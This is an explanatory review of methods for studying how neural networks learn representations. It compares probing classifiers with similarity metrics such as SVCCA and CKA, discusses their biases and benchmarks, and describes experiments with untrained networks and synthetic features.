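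A language model uses its hidden state at each word to predict the next one. Saphra and Lopez therefore trained their main taggers to predict the next word's tag, whereas most probing studies test for properties of the current word. They trained a second set of taggers to predict the current word's tag and a third on randomly shuffled labels. The table gives the accuracy of each.

| Labels | Classes | Next word | Current word | Shuffled labels |
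|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 17 | 50% | 93% | 21% |
| Part of speech, fine | 36 | 51% | 95% | 14% |
| Semantic, coarse | 14 | 55% | 91% | 22% |
| Semantic, fine | 67 | 50% | 88% | 17% |
| Topic | 100 | 36% | 37% | 5% |

Saphra and Lopez computed SVCCA between the language model at each epoch and the finished tagger. The tagger stayed fixed, so any change in the score came from the language model. The shuffled-label taggers gave a lower baseline, since similarity to them cannot come from meaningful labels. For an upper limit, they trained a second language model on the same text from a different random start. The first model's similarity to the finished second model rose during training to about 0.64, so they did not expect similarity to any tagger to exceed that.

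The probe in this comparison followed a design from a 2017 study of translation models by Belinkov and colleagues. It passed a hidden layer's activations through a ReLU layer and then a softmax, which made it somewhat more powerful than a linear probe. Saphra and Lopez trained it to predict the current word's tag and, separately, the next word's tag.

### Flat probes and moving similarities

The probe curves stayed nearly flat over the 50 epochs for both targets. The SVCCA curves moved, and they moved differently in different layers.

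In the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the tagger for coarse parts of speech, less similar to the semantic taggers, and least similar to the topic tagger, for which similarity also took longest to settle. From these curves, Saphra and Lopez concluded that the model learned part of speech before topic. In the first recurrent layer, similarity to every tagger fell before it rose. The embedding layer began very similar to the taggers' embedding layers and then became less so. Saphra and Lopez took this to mean that the model first learned simple word properties useful for any language task and later replaced them with ones specific to predicting words.

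The oddest result was that, in the recurrent layers, the language model was more similar to the tagger trained on shuffled topic labels than to the one trained on the real labels.

Some of the rankings depended on the choice of tagger. When Saphra and Lopez switched to taggers for the current word, the curves kept roughly the same shapes, but similarity to the coarse part-of-speech tagger dropped sharply and similarity to the fine-grained one became the highest. They also trained the taggers on different text, using Wikipedia articles from the language model's own training data for coarse part of speech and topic, and a separate corpus for the other three. This mismatch does not affect the comparison between coarse part of speech and topic, because both taggers used the same articles.

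*Language Models Learn POS First*, a three-page workshop paper by Saphra and Lopez (2018), reported an earlier form of the result. The language model's similarity to a part-of-speech tagger was high from the start, rose until the first cut in step size, then fell slightly and levelled off. Its similarity to a topic tagger rose throughout training. Saphra and Lopez also measured whether the gradient for each word, which determines how an update changes the network, was concentrated on a few neurons or spread over many. For frequent closed-class words, such as pronouns and prepositions, the gradient was concentrated early and soon stabilised. For frequent nouns and verbs, it kept getting more concentrated. Saphra and Lopez suggest that closed-class words mainly signal syntax, while open-class words such as nouns and verbs mainly signal topic. If so, the gradient results fit the same order of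 learning, but they are indirect evidence because they show how training changes the network for a word, not what a layer contains.

### The case for replacing probes

Saphra and Lopez argued that SVCCA was more sensitive than a probe, took less computation, and compared each layer with a layer of the same kind.

The language model's loss fell during training, and SVCCA between each epoch and the final model showed that the hidden layers were changing substantially. The probes detected almost none of this change, so Saphra and Lopez judged them ineffective.

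Saphra and Lopez also had a possible explanation for the flat curves. In 2018 Zhang and Bowman had found that, with enough labelled examples, a probe trained on random word vectors often beats one trained on the layers of a real network. Random vectors keep every word distinct, so a probe can memorise the most frequent tag for each word, which for many words is nearly always correct. In a draft of February 2019, Saphra and Lopez presented the flat curves as evidence that their own probes were doing this. In the April 2019 version, they replaced this with the more cautious claim that the probes were not reflecting improvements in the word representations. Their verdict on probes is the same in both versions. The later wording fits the evidence better, since they had not tested their probes for memorisation, but it leaves the flat curves unexplained.

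SVCCA took much less computation than probing. Training and testing a probe for coarse part of speech requires running the language model over about 953,000 tokens at each checkpoint, while SVCCA needs only the 191,000 tokens of test text, without labels. With fifty checkpoints and five sets of labels, probing also requires training 250 probes for every layer, while SVCCA requires only five taggers for the whole run. Saphra and Lopez reported that their SVCCA experiments took hours and the probes took days. Raghu and colleagues had recommended the metric partly for this reason. Some of the difference came from the implementation, which ran the language model again for every pass of the probe. Storing the activations once would have narrowed the gap.

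Comparing embedding layers only with embedding layers, and recurrent layers only with recurrent layers, avoids a mistake in interpreting probe results. If a probe finds part of speech in a recurrent layer but not in the embedding layer, the property does not necessarily depend on context. The embedding layer might encode it in a form that a recurrent layer can use but a feedforward probe cannot, because the probe has no memory of earlier words.

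In the 2018 experiment, the positions of the layers in the tagger and the language model matched only approximately. The tagger's single recurrent layer fed an output layer, as did the language model's second recurrent layer. The language model's first recurrent layer fed another recurrent layer, so it had no direct counterpart in the tagger. In *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models*, the doctoral thesis that reprints the study, Saphra (2021) conceded that no theory requires two modules of the same type to be similar, even when they occupy similar positions. She defended the assumption that they are similar on the grounds that several studies had found this in practice. This evidence makes a high similarity score meaningful but doesn't establish how to interpret a low one.

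### Whether the flat curve was wrong

At 1,400 tokens per update, one epoch of this training run took about 162,000 updates, so the first measurement came after the network had read all 227 million tokens. If part of speech became decodable within the first few thousand updates, an accurate probe curve would be high after epoch 1 and stay there through epoch 50. In the workshop paper, Saphra and Lopez described part-of-speech structure as "effectively represented immediately", which supports this possibility.

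The closest later test, *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023), measured much earlier in training. It probed BERT models trained from five random starts. The earliest public checkpoint, at 20,000 updates, already contained close to the final amount of information for many tasks, so the researchers trained their own models to obtain 29 earlier checkpoints. Probe scores climbed steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 updates, a rise that measurements starting at update 162,000 would have missed. The part-of-speech score passed 90% of its final value during that rise.

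The two training runs are not directly comparable, because each BERT update covered more text. Ten thousand BERT updates cover 2.56 million sentence pairs, which is more text than one epoch of the 2018 run if pairs average more than about 90 tokens. The climb might therefore have extended beyond Saphra and Lopez's first checkpoint if measured by text instead of updates. The later study does establish that probe curves can rise sharply during training, so probes are not generally insensitive to learning.

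Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also found that topic converged in the same early period as part of speech, without the large delay that Saphra and Lopez saw in 2018. However, Müller-Eberstein's team used topic labels from newsgroups, and their network was a transformer. They also found that a stricter probe score, which accounts for how complex the probe has to be, kept improving for part of speech after the ordinary score had levelled off. Saphra and Lopez were therefore right that a representation can change while a probe's score stays flat, although in this case a better way of scoring the probe revealed the change.

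Their probes may also have had little room to improve. The taggers in the table show roughly how well a probe could do, since each was a whole LSTM trained for the task. The tagger reached 93% on the current word's coarse part of speech but only 50% on the next word's, largely because text is unpredictable. After "the old", the next word could be a noun or another adjective, and no representation of the first two words can determine which. If a probe's score was already close to the tagger's, it would stay flat however much the layer changed.

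Language-model loss is a poor standard for judging a part-of-speech probe, because it can fall for reasons that have little to do with part of speech, such as better predictions of names or stock phrases. Saphra and Lopez argued that later training benefits increasingly from long-range information such as topic. If so, the loss should keep falling after the model's representation of part of speech has stopped improving. Their other standard, similarity to the final model, responds to any change in a layer, even one unrelated to tags. They also computed that similarity with SVCCA, the method whose superiority was in question.

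The topic result is harder to dismiss. The topic taggers reached only 36% and 37%, so a topic probe may have had room to improve, and the SVCCA curve for topic rose late in training. If the layers were gaining topic information, a flat topic probe missed it, but the evidence for that gain is the SVCCA rise itself.

### What else can raise a similarity score

Two networks that process the same sentences have much in common even when their tasks differ. In 2018, for example, the language model's similarity to taggers trained on shuffled labels was well above zero. In her thesis, Saphra called this baseline similarity high and inferred that LSTMs retain the structure of their input even when the labels are random.

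Similarity to the second language model also grew during training, although no tags were involved. Growing similarity to a part-of-speech tagger may therefore partly reflect growing similarity to any fully trained LSTM that reads English. Subtracting the shuffled-label tagger's score from the real tagger's score at each epoch would remove some of this shared growth. Saphra and Lopez plotted both curves, but they based their conclusions about the order of learning mainly on the unadjusted scores.

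For topic, the subtraction gives a negative number, which is difficult to interpret as an amount of topic information. In the February 2019 draft, Saphra and Lopez suggested that the model did not yet capture enough context to identify the topic. In the April version, they suggested that it had removed that context early in training. The same curve fits both explanations, as well as a third that does not depend on how much topic information the language model holds. A topic tagger can discard grammar and word order, which a next-word predictor needs, while training on shuffled labels does not particularly encourage a tagger to discard either. The real topic tagger might then resemble the language model less than the tagger trained on shuffled labels does.

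A later study that used the method in place of probes ran into similar difficulties. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Understanding Domain Learning in Language Models Through Subpopulation Analysis*, trained one BERT model on Amazon reviews from five product categories and others on a single category each, then compared them with SVCCA after every epoch. Similarity was higher in the first layer than in the last, by 0.428 for the model trained on book reviews. When they compared ten untrained networks with random weights in the same way, the gap was still 0.139, about a third as large. They concluded that depth alone could not explain the whole effect, and advised caution in applying linear methods such as SVCCA to nonlinear networks.

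Zhao and colleagues also pointed out that a low score can mean either that the general model handles a category well without storing anything specific to it, or that it lacks the capacity to store what it needs. Telling these apart requires checking how well the model performs on that category. The low score for topic in the 2018 study is ambiguous in a similar way.

### Too many differences at once

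The 2018 comparison cannot isolate the effect of measuring geometry, because the two methods differed in several other respects:

- The probe learned directly from the language model's activations. The tagger learned from raw text and never had access to them.
- The probe was a nonlinear feedforward classifier. SVCCA searches for linear correlations, and the tagger on the other side of the comparison was recurrent.
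- The probe's score counted correct labels. SVCCA averaged over all the directions that survived its truncation step, including those unrelated to the labels.

A more controlled test would change one of these at a time. For example, it could score the same probe by both cross-entropy and accuracy, or compute the similarity between the language model's activations and the labels directly, without a tagger. If cross-entropy changed while accuracy stayed flat, the problem would be the scoring, not the use of a probe.

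A large change in a score during training is not informative if the score changes as much with a different random seed. Saphra and Lopez compared the curves by eye for one language model and did not estimate how much either score would vary if they retrained the model, the taggers or the probes. They trained the second language model only to set the upper limit.

By 2021 Saphra had also pointed out that nobody had shown that a language model performs better when it is more similar to a tagger. She called this result essential for confirming that similarity analysis avoids a known flaw of probes, whose accuracy need not correlate with the model's accuracy. Probes had failed in 2018 partly because their scores did not track the language model's improvement, and similarity analysis had not yet passed a similar test.

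She still described probes as insufficiently sensitive to subtle changes during training, but her main objection was now that a probe's accuracy gives no interpretable account of how a representation space is organised. This objection would apply even if probe accuracy had risen steadily throughout training instead of staying flat. It does not require giving up probes, since a researcher can use both probes and geometric measures on the same checkpoints. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), for example, reports a geometric measure for the Pythia language models alongside the accuracy of real and control probes.

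## Tests on untrained, altered and differently seeded networks

Saphra and Lopez's probe and SVCCA curves could not be checked against a correct answer, because nobody knew how much part-of-speech information their language model gained from one epoch to the next. Later experiments use differences that the researchers created or already knew about: they compare a trained network with an untrained one, delete part of a representation, or retrain the same network from another random seed. A good measure should respond strongly to changes that matter (sensitivity) and weakly to changes that do not (specificity).

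### Speech networks before and after training

Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, used both probes and RSA to look for phonemes in three networks that take speech as input. A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another, as "b" and "p" distinguish "bat" from "pat". The first network was a transformer that transcribes speech, with a word error rate of 2.6% on clean recordings. The second was a recurrent network that matches photographs with spoken captions. The third had nearly the same recurrent design but transcribed the captions, with an error rate of 24.4%. For each network, they also analysed a copy with random, untrained weights.

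They applied each method both to single frames, which cover a few milliseconds of sound, and to whole utterances, for which they pooled the activation vectors over time.

| Method | Single frame | Whole utterance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Predicts the phoneme at that moment | Predicts which phonemes occur anywhere in the utterance |
| RSA | Correlates the similarity of two frames' vectors with whether their phonemes match | Correlates the similarity of two pooled vectors with the similarity of the two phoneme strings |

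Scope (whole utterances or single frames) mattered as much as the choice between the probe and RSA, a geometric measure. On whole utterances, both methods clearly separated the trained networks from the untrained ones, and in the recurrent networks the gap opened in the early recurrent layers. On single frames, RSA gave low correlations for both trained and untrained networks. The single-frame probe separated the trained transformer from its untrained copy, but in the photograph-matching network its scores before and after training were close at every layer. Chrupała and colleagues note that if they had used only this probe, they would have concluded that training only weakly affects how recurrent networks encode phonology.

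The single-frame probe may still have measured decodability correctly. Sound already contains information about phonemes, and a recurrent layer with random weights mixes each frame with the ones before it, which can make phonemes easier for a linear classifier to identify. The probe's score rose with depth in the untrained recurrent networks but stayed flat in the untrained transformer, where every position mixes in all the others from the first layer on.

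Single-frame RSA may have been limited statistically by how few pairs of frames share a phoneme. If one pair in 40 does and the similarities are normally distributed, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.37, even when every matching pair is more similar than every mismatched one.

In the whole-utterance results, part of the gap comes from averaging the activations over time. For an untrained recurrent network, this brings them close to zero, which left the probe with little information. The two scopes also measure different things, and whole-utterance RSA accounts for phoneme order while the whole-utterance probe does not.

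Most of the untrained networks' scores were well above zero, and some were close to those of the trained networks. Chrupała and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting an untrained baseline. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) supports this recommendation. Its untrained networks predicted activity in a macaque brain region with a mean correlation of 0.162, compared with 0.355 for trained networks. Without the baseline, a reader might attribute the whole 0.355 to learning.

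The baseline can depend on how researchers process the data. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) re-examines an earlier RSA result in which an untrained network matched human visual cortex better than a trained one did. The paper traces this advantage to a normalisation convention that let the overall strength of the response to each image dominate the distances, especially in the untrained network.

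### Control tasks and selectivity

An untrained baseline shows what the network's architecture contributes to a score, but not how much the probe has learned by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a separate check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw a tag at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context. If "dog" draws "verb", it is a verb throughout.
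3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and score it on held-out text.
4. Subtract this score from the probe's score on the real tags. The difference is its selectivity.

The random tags have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model with two bidirectional LSTM layers. On the first layer, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

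Raw accuracy was most misleading in the comparison with an untrained network. The table gives results for the linear probe. The untrained network is a bidirectional LSTM with random weights that takes ELMo's trained word embeddings as input.

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
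| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes on ELMo's second layer are barely more accurate than probes on a network with random weights, but the second layer has the highest selectivity of the three representations. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained network rely on word identity, while probes on the second layer have to use something that ELMo learned.

This inference is reasonable, but selectivity can be misleading in studies of learning dynamics. Selectivity rises by 10.8 points between the untrained network and the second layer, but only 0.3 of those points come from better part-of-speech accuracy, and the other 10.5 come from worse accuracy on the random tags. If a network's representations gradually lost information about word identity, selectivity could rise from checkpoint to checkpoint while part of speech stayed exactly as decodable. *Understanding AI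 from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That interpretation is safer for a single layer than for a trend, which is easier to interpret if researchers plot both accuracies.

Accuracy distinguished trained from untrained networks more clearly when Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. The simplest of these probes scored 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer. A word's identity predicts its part of speech much better than its place in a sentence, so the untrained network left more room for improvement on this task.

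*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. It tests a method in which the language model itself produces the label in response to a prompt. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper's explanation is that a representation may itself help with randomly assigned labels, so control accuracy does not measure the probe alone.

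Control tasks remain in use, and researchers now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by a mean of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. Chance on this scale is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

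### Description length

Selectivity requires a second task. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead changed how the probe is scored on the original task. In their setup, a sender has both the representations and the labels, and a receiver has only the representations. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels, which is lower when the representations make the labels easier to predict.

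Their online code can use any ordinary probe. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without compression. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and move on to the next block, roughly doubling the data each time. With $n$ labels, $K$ classes and blocks that end at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$, the total length is

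$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $x$ stands for the representations, $y$ for the labels and $\theta_i$ for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. A probe that needs many examples makes expensive predictions in the early blocks, so the total reflects both its final quality and how quickly it got there.

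Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, in which the sender transmits the probe itself along with the labels. A more complex probe, with many precisely set weights, takes more bits to send. The online code is instead longer when the probe needs more data to learn the task, but the two codes gave similar results in most tests.

On ELMo's embedding layer, a large probe scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random ones. Judged by accuracy, the layer would seem to encode the random tags better. But the description length, measured with the online code, was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

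Description length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds for the probe. With one seed, accuracy was higher for ELMo's first layer than for its second (97.48% against 97.31%), but with another it was lower (97.38% against 97.48%). Description length was clearly shorter for the first layer with all five seeds tested. This stability matters for checkpoint studies, because successive representations may differ by less than the noise in a probe's accuracy.

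The comparison with untrained weights is less clear-cut. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embedding layer with random ones. In the first layer, part-of-speech accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.7%, and the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The error rate nearly doubled, from 2.2% to 4.3%, a larger proportional change than the growth in code length. Some of the apparent insensitivity of probes therefore comes from reporting accuracy when it is near its ceiling. The variational and online codes disagreed in one case, coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing) in the second layer. The variational code was slightly longer with trained weights than with random ones, at 56.8 against 54.3 kilobits, while the online code was shorter, at 55 against 65.

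These fixes partly address the criticism that probes are insensitive. A probe can still detect changes in how easily a property can be extracted after its accuracy has levelled off, and description length measures this more directly than selectivity does. Neither fix makes a probe sensitive to changes unrelated to its labels, and such changes may account for some of what SVCCA recorded in 2018. Both studies also compared trained networks with random ones rather than following a network through training. More direct evidence comes from the BERT checkpoints of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, on which a stricter score of this kind kept improving.

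### Deleting components and changing seeds

In 2021, Ding and colleagues used similar tests to compare three representation metrics, CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA. Projection-weighted CCA is a variant of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the representation.

The first test was for specificity. Two BERT models trained from different seeds behave much alike, so a metric should place layer 7 of one model close to layer 7 of the other. Projection-weighted CCA instead placed these two layers further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer in its own network. CKA distinguished the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same network, and Procrustes distance could distinguish layers that were at least four or five layers apart. This agrees with the original tests of CKA by Kornblith and colleagues. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn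 the Same Things?* (2020) recounts that, in those tests, linear CKA reliably matched corresponding layers across seeds, while several other measures did not.

The sensitivity test reversed the order of the metrics. Ding and colleagues removed principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance, and trained a linear probe for sentiment on what remained. They counted a change as detectable once a metric's distance between the intact and reduced layers exceeded its usual distance between two seeds. The probe was 80% accurate on the intact layer, and chance was 50%.

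| Metric | Share of components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA registered the deletions, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

Ding and colleagues then built a benchmark from the same idea. They assembled representations that differed in some way and used the best-performing one as the reference. For each of the others, they recorded its distance from the reference and the difference in performance. The rank correlation between these two lists measures how consistently larger distances go with larger differences in performance, and it equals 1 if they always do.

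| What varied | Measure of function | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer, BERT | Probe: question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer, BERT | Probe: sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components, BERT | Probe: sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Model's accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
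| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Model's accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Model's accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed, image classifier | Model's accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computed |

No metric did best on every test. Procrustes distance was the most consistent and had the highest average on the language tests, at 0.58, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for projection-weighted CCA.

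The top three rows use probe accuracy as the standard for judging metrics. If probe accuracy missed important changes in a representation, a high correlation with it would not be a reason to trust a metric. Saphra and Lopez had proposed a metric to replace probes, and three years later Ding and colleagues used probes to decide which metrics to trust. These positions are partly compatible because the benchmark used changes that greatly affected probe accuracy. For the same reason, the benchmark does not show which metric to trust when probe accuracy stays flat, as it did in 2018.

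The correlations are much weaker in the lower rows, which use the model's own accuracy. These rows also cast doubt on the assumption that a change of seed does not matter. The models in the fourth row differed only in their fine-tuning seed, yet their accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Projection-weighted CCA, which had failed the specificity test by being too sensitive to seeds, tracked these differences best. The distance between models with different seeds is useful for judging the size of a change, but some of it may reflect real differences in behaviour.

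In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) measured how well different metrics separate trained from untrained networks. They compared 19 vision models, including versions of four architectures with random weights. They reported this separation as $d'$, the gap between two groups of scores in units of their typical spread. Procrustes distance averaged 3.73 and CCA 0.57. They also trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and compared the models' decisions image by image. Even the weakest of these comparisons had a $d'$ of 1.68, about three times that of CCA.

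Bo and colleagues also evaluated the metrics by how well they correlated with the same decisions. The correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for CKA, 0.53 for RSA and 0.22 for CCA. They call these decisions behaviour, but the decisions come from classifiers trained on frozen activations, and such classifiers are probes. An untrained network probably supports a less accurate classifier, which would account for part of the separation. Even so, probes responded to training far more strongly in this test than CCA, the family of metrics that includes SVCCA.

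### The ReSi benchmark

Ding and colleagues compared only a handful of metrics. ReSi, the 2025 benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, covers 24 on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Its six tests ask whether a metric can

- track differences in accuracy between networks trained from different seeds,
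- track differences in those networks' individual predictions,
- separate networks trained on correct labels from networks trained on wholly or partly random ones,
- separate networks that rely to different degrees on a planted shortcut,
- separate networks trained with different amounts of data augmentation, such as altered copies of the training examples,
- give lower similarity to layers that are further apart.

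The first two tests use the networks' own outputs instead of separate probes. They still depend on linear readouts, because ReSi examines the last hidden layer and a network's output layer is usually a linear classifier applied to that layer.

Klabunde and colleagues ranked the metrics on every combination of test, dataset and architecture, and then ordered them by median rank.

| Metric | Language | Vision | Graphs |
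|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1st | 8th | 11th |
| Procrustes distance | 7th | 6th | 10th |
| RSA | 5th | 13th | 2nd |
| SVCCA | 8th | 22nd | 19th |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 17th | 16th | 22nd |

The best metric for vision was Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use. It finds the nearest neighbours of each input in both representations and measures how much the two sets overlap. SVCCA ranked near the bottom outside language, and in language it came behind CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance. The 2018 study had a sound reason to try a representation-space metric, but later tests do not show that SVCCA is an especially good one.

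A measure can also rank high overall and still fail particular tests. In Klabunde and colleagues' results for BERT models that classify the sentiment of film reviews, CKA correlated at 0.48 with differences in the models' individual predictions and at −0.06 with differences in their accuracy, which was indistinguishable from zero. Even the correlation with predictions leaves most of the variation unexplained. The seed tests also use few networks. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes ten seeds per setting, which give 45 pairs of models that are not independent of one another.

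ReSi provides indirect evidence about learning dynamics because it compares fully trained networks. None of its tests measures whether a metric can order the checkpoints of a single run or detect when a network acquires a property. The test with random labels comes closest because it involves a known difference in what the networks had to learn. In that test, CKA and SVCCA separated an image classifier's groups perfectly, scoring 1.00, while Procrustes distance scored 0.72. On the BERT models, CKA scored 0.59, SVCCA 0.64 and Procrustes distance 0.49.

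### Errors in estimating CKA

The benchmarks above treat a metric's value as exact, but researchers estimate it from a limited number of inputs, which can badly distort CKA. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), which uses similarity to trace which language models derive from which, found that CKA gives high scores to unrelated random representations when there are many neurons and few inputs.

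The cause is the diagonal of the similarity matrices. Every input is highly similar to itself in any representation, so the diagonals of two matrices agree even when nothing else does. With few inputs, the diagonal is a large part of the matrix. For two unrelated representations with $N$ inputs and $D$ independent, equally variable neurons each, the formula for linear CKA gives approximately

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{D}{D+N}.$$

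With 4,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.8 for representations with nothing in common. With 500 neurons and 10,000 inputs it is 0.05.

One remedy for this bias is a debiased estimator that removes the diagonal terms. In the same paper, it largely eliminated the false similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses a correction that works for any metric. It shuffles the inputs of one representation so that they no longer correspond to those of the other, measures the remaining similarity, and adjusts the original score accordingly. For CKA, the corrected scores closely match those from the debiased estimator.

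The correction can overturn a finding. Earlier research had reported that different models' representations grow more alike as the models get larger. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that after calibration this trend largely disappeared from CKA but remained in a measure of shared nearest neighbours, although the contrast may depend partly on how the calibration handled multiple layers.

Two further papers address problems that debiasing does not solve. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular corrected estimator can give arbitrarily low values for perfectly aligned representations if researchers observe only a sample of the neurons. This is mainly a problem for brain recordings, since researchers can usually read every neuron of an artificial network. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) points out that CKA has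 no unbiased estimator, because it divides by each representation's overall scale, which also has to be estimated from the sample. The paper proposes a related distance that needs fewer inputs.

In a checkpoint study, the bias can raise some parts of the curve more than others, even though the numbers of neurons and inputs normally stay the same. When some directions have more variance than others, the $D$ in the formula is replaced by the effective number of dimensions, here the participation ratio of the variances, which training can change. Suppose two unrelated networks each go from 500 effective dimensions to 50 during training, and a researcher compares them on 1,000 inputs. Uncorrected CKA between them would fall from about 0.33 to 0.05, although they had nothing in common at either point.

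## Experiments with features planted in the training data

Comparing trained networks with untrained or reseeded ones shows how strongly a measure responds to training, but nobody has a complete list of what those networks learned. Some researchers therefore generate artificial data in which they control every feature of the input and decide which features the network has to compute. They can then check how well the network's layers represent each feature.

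### What training did to colour, shape and texture

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of single objects, each with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to identify one of these features while the other two varied independently. They used linear probes to test the upper layers for all three features before and after training.

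Before any training, a probe could decode colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Shape was harder to decode, and texture hardest. Training the network to identify one of these features made that feature easier to decode, except where it was already perfectly decodable, as colour was in this layer. The other two features became harder to decode, though probe accuracy for them stayed above chance.

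When two features both predicted the label perfectly, the networks came to represent colour far more strongly than shape, and shape far more strongly than texture. The features had the same order of decodability in the untrained networks. In some layers, the less strongly represented feature became less decodable than it had been before training.

### An easy and a hard feature with separate outputs

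When features compete to predict one label, a weakly represented feature may simply be one that the network does not need. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. Their basic network had four hidden layers and took a string of zeros and ones as input. Five of the inputs, $A$, $W$, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, determined the two features, and the rest were noise:

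$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2.$$

The network only has to copy an input to compute the easy feature. In the main runs, four inputs carried the same value $A$, to match the hard feature's four inputs, but a single copy gave similar results. The hard feature is 1 when an odd number of its four inputs are 1. Changing any one of them changes the feature's value, and no single input is correlated with it, so the network has to combine all four nonlinearly.

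The two features were statistically independent. By the end of training, the network identified both perfectly on held-out inputs, so it had learned the rules and not just memorised examples. Both outputs were linear readouts of the same last hidden layer, so the features also played the same role from that layer on.

To measure how strongly the layer represented each feature, Lampinen and colleagues reversed the direction of a probe. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the activation vector $h$ from the feature's value and calculated the share of the layer's variance that it explains. If $\hat h_f$ is the prediction and $\bar h$ the average activation vector,

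$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat h_f \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2} = \frac{p(1-p)\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}.$$

The second form holds for binary features. Here $p$ is the share of inputs in which the feature is present, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activation vectors for inputs with and without it.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same experiment, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%. Linear CKA with the labels would show the same tenfold gap, because for a given layer CKA equals $R_f^2$ times a factor that is the same for every feature.

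The gap also affects attempts to simplify a layer. The first two principal components, the directions of greatest variance, separated inputs only by the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept just those two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one.

### Learning order, prevalence and position

The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, so the gap in explained variance might reflect learning order instead of difficulty. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it, then added the easy one. The hard feature explained more variance at first, but the easy feature soon explained more.

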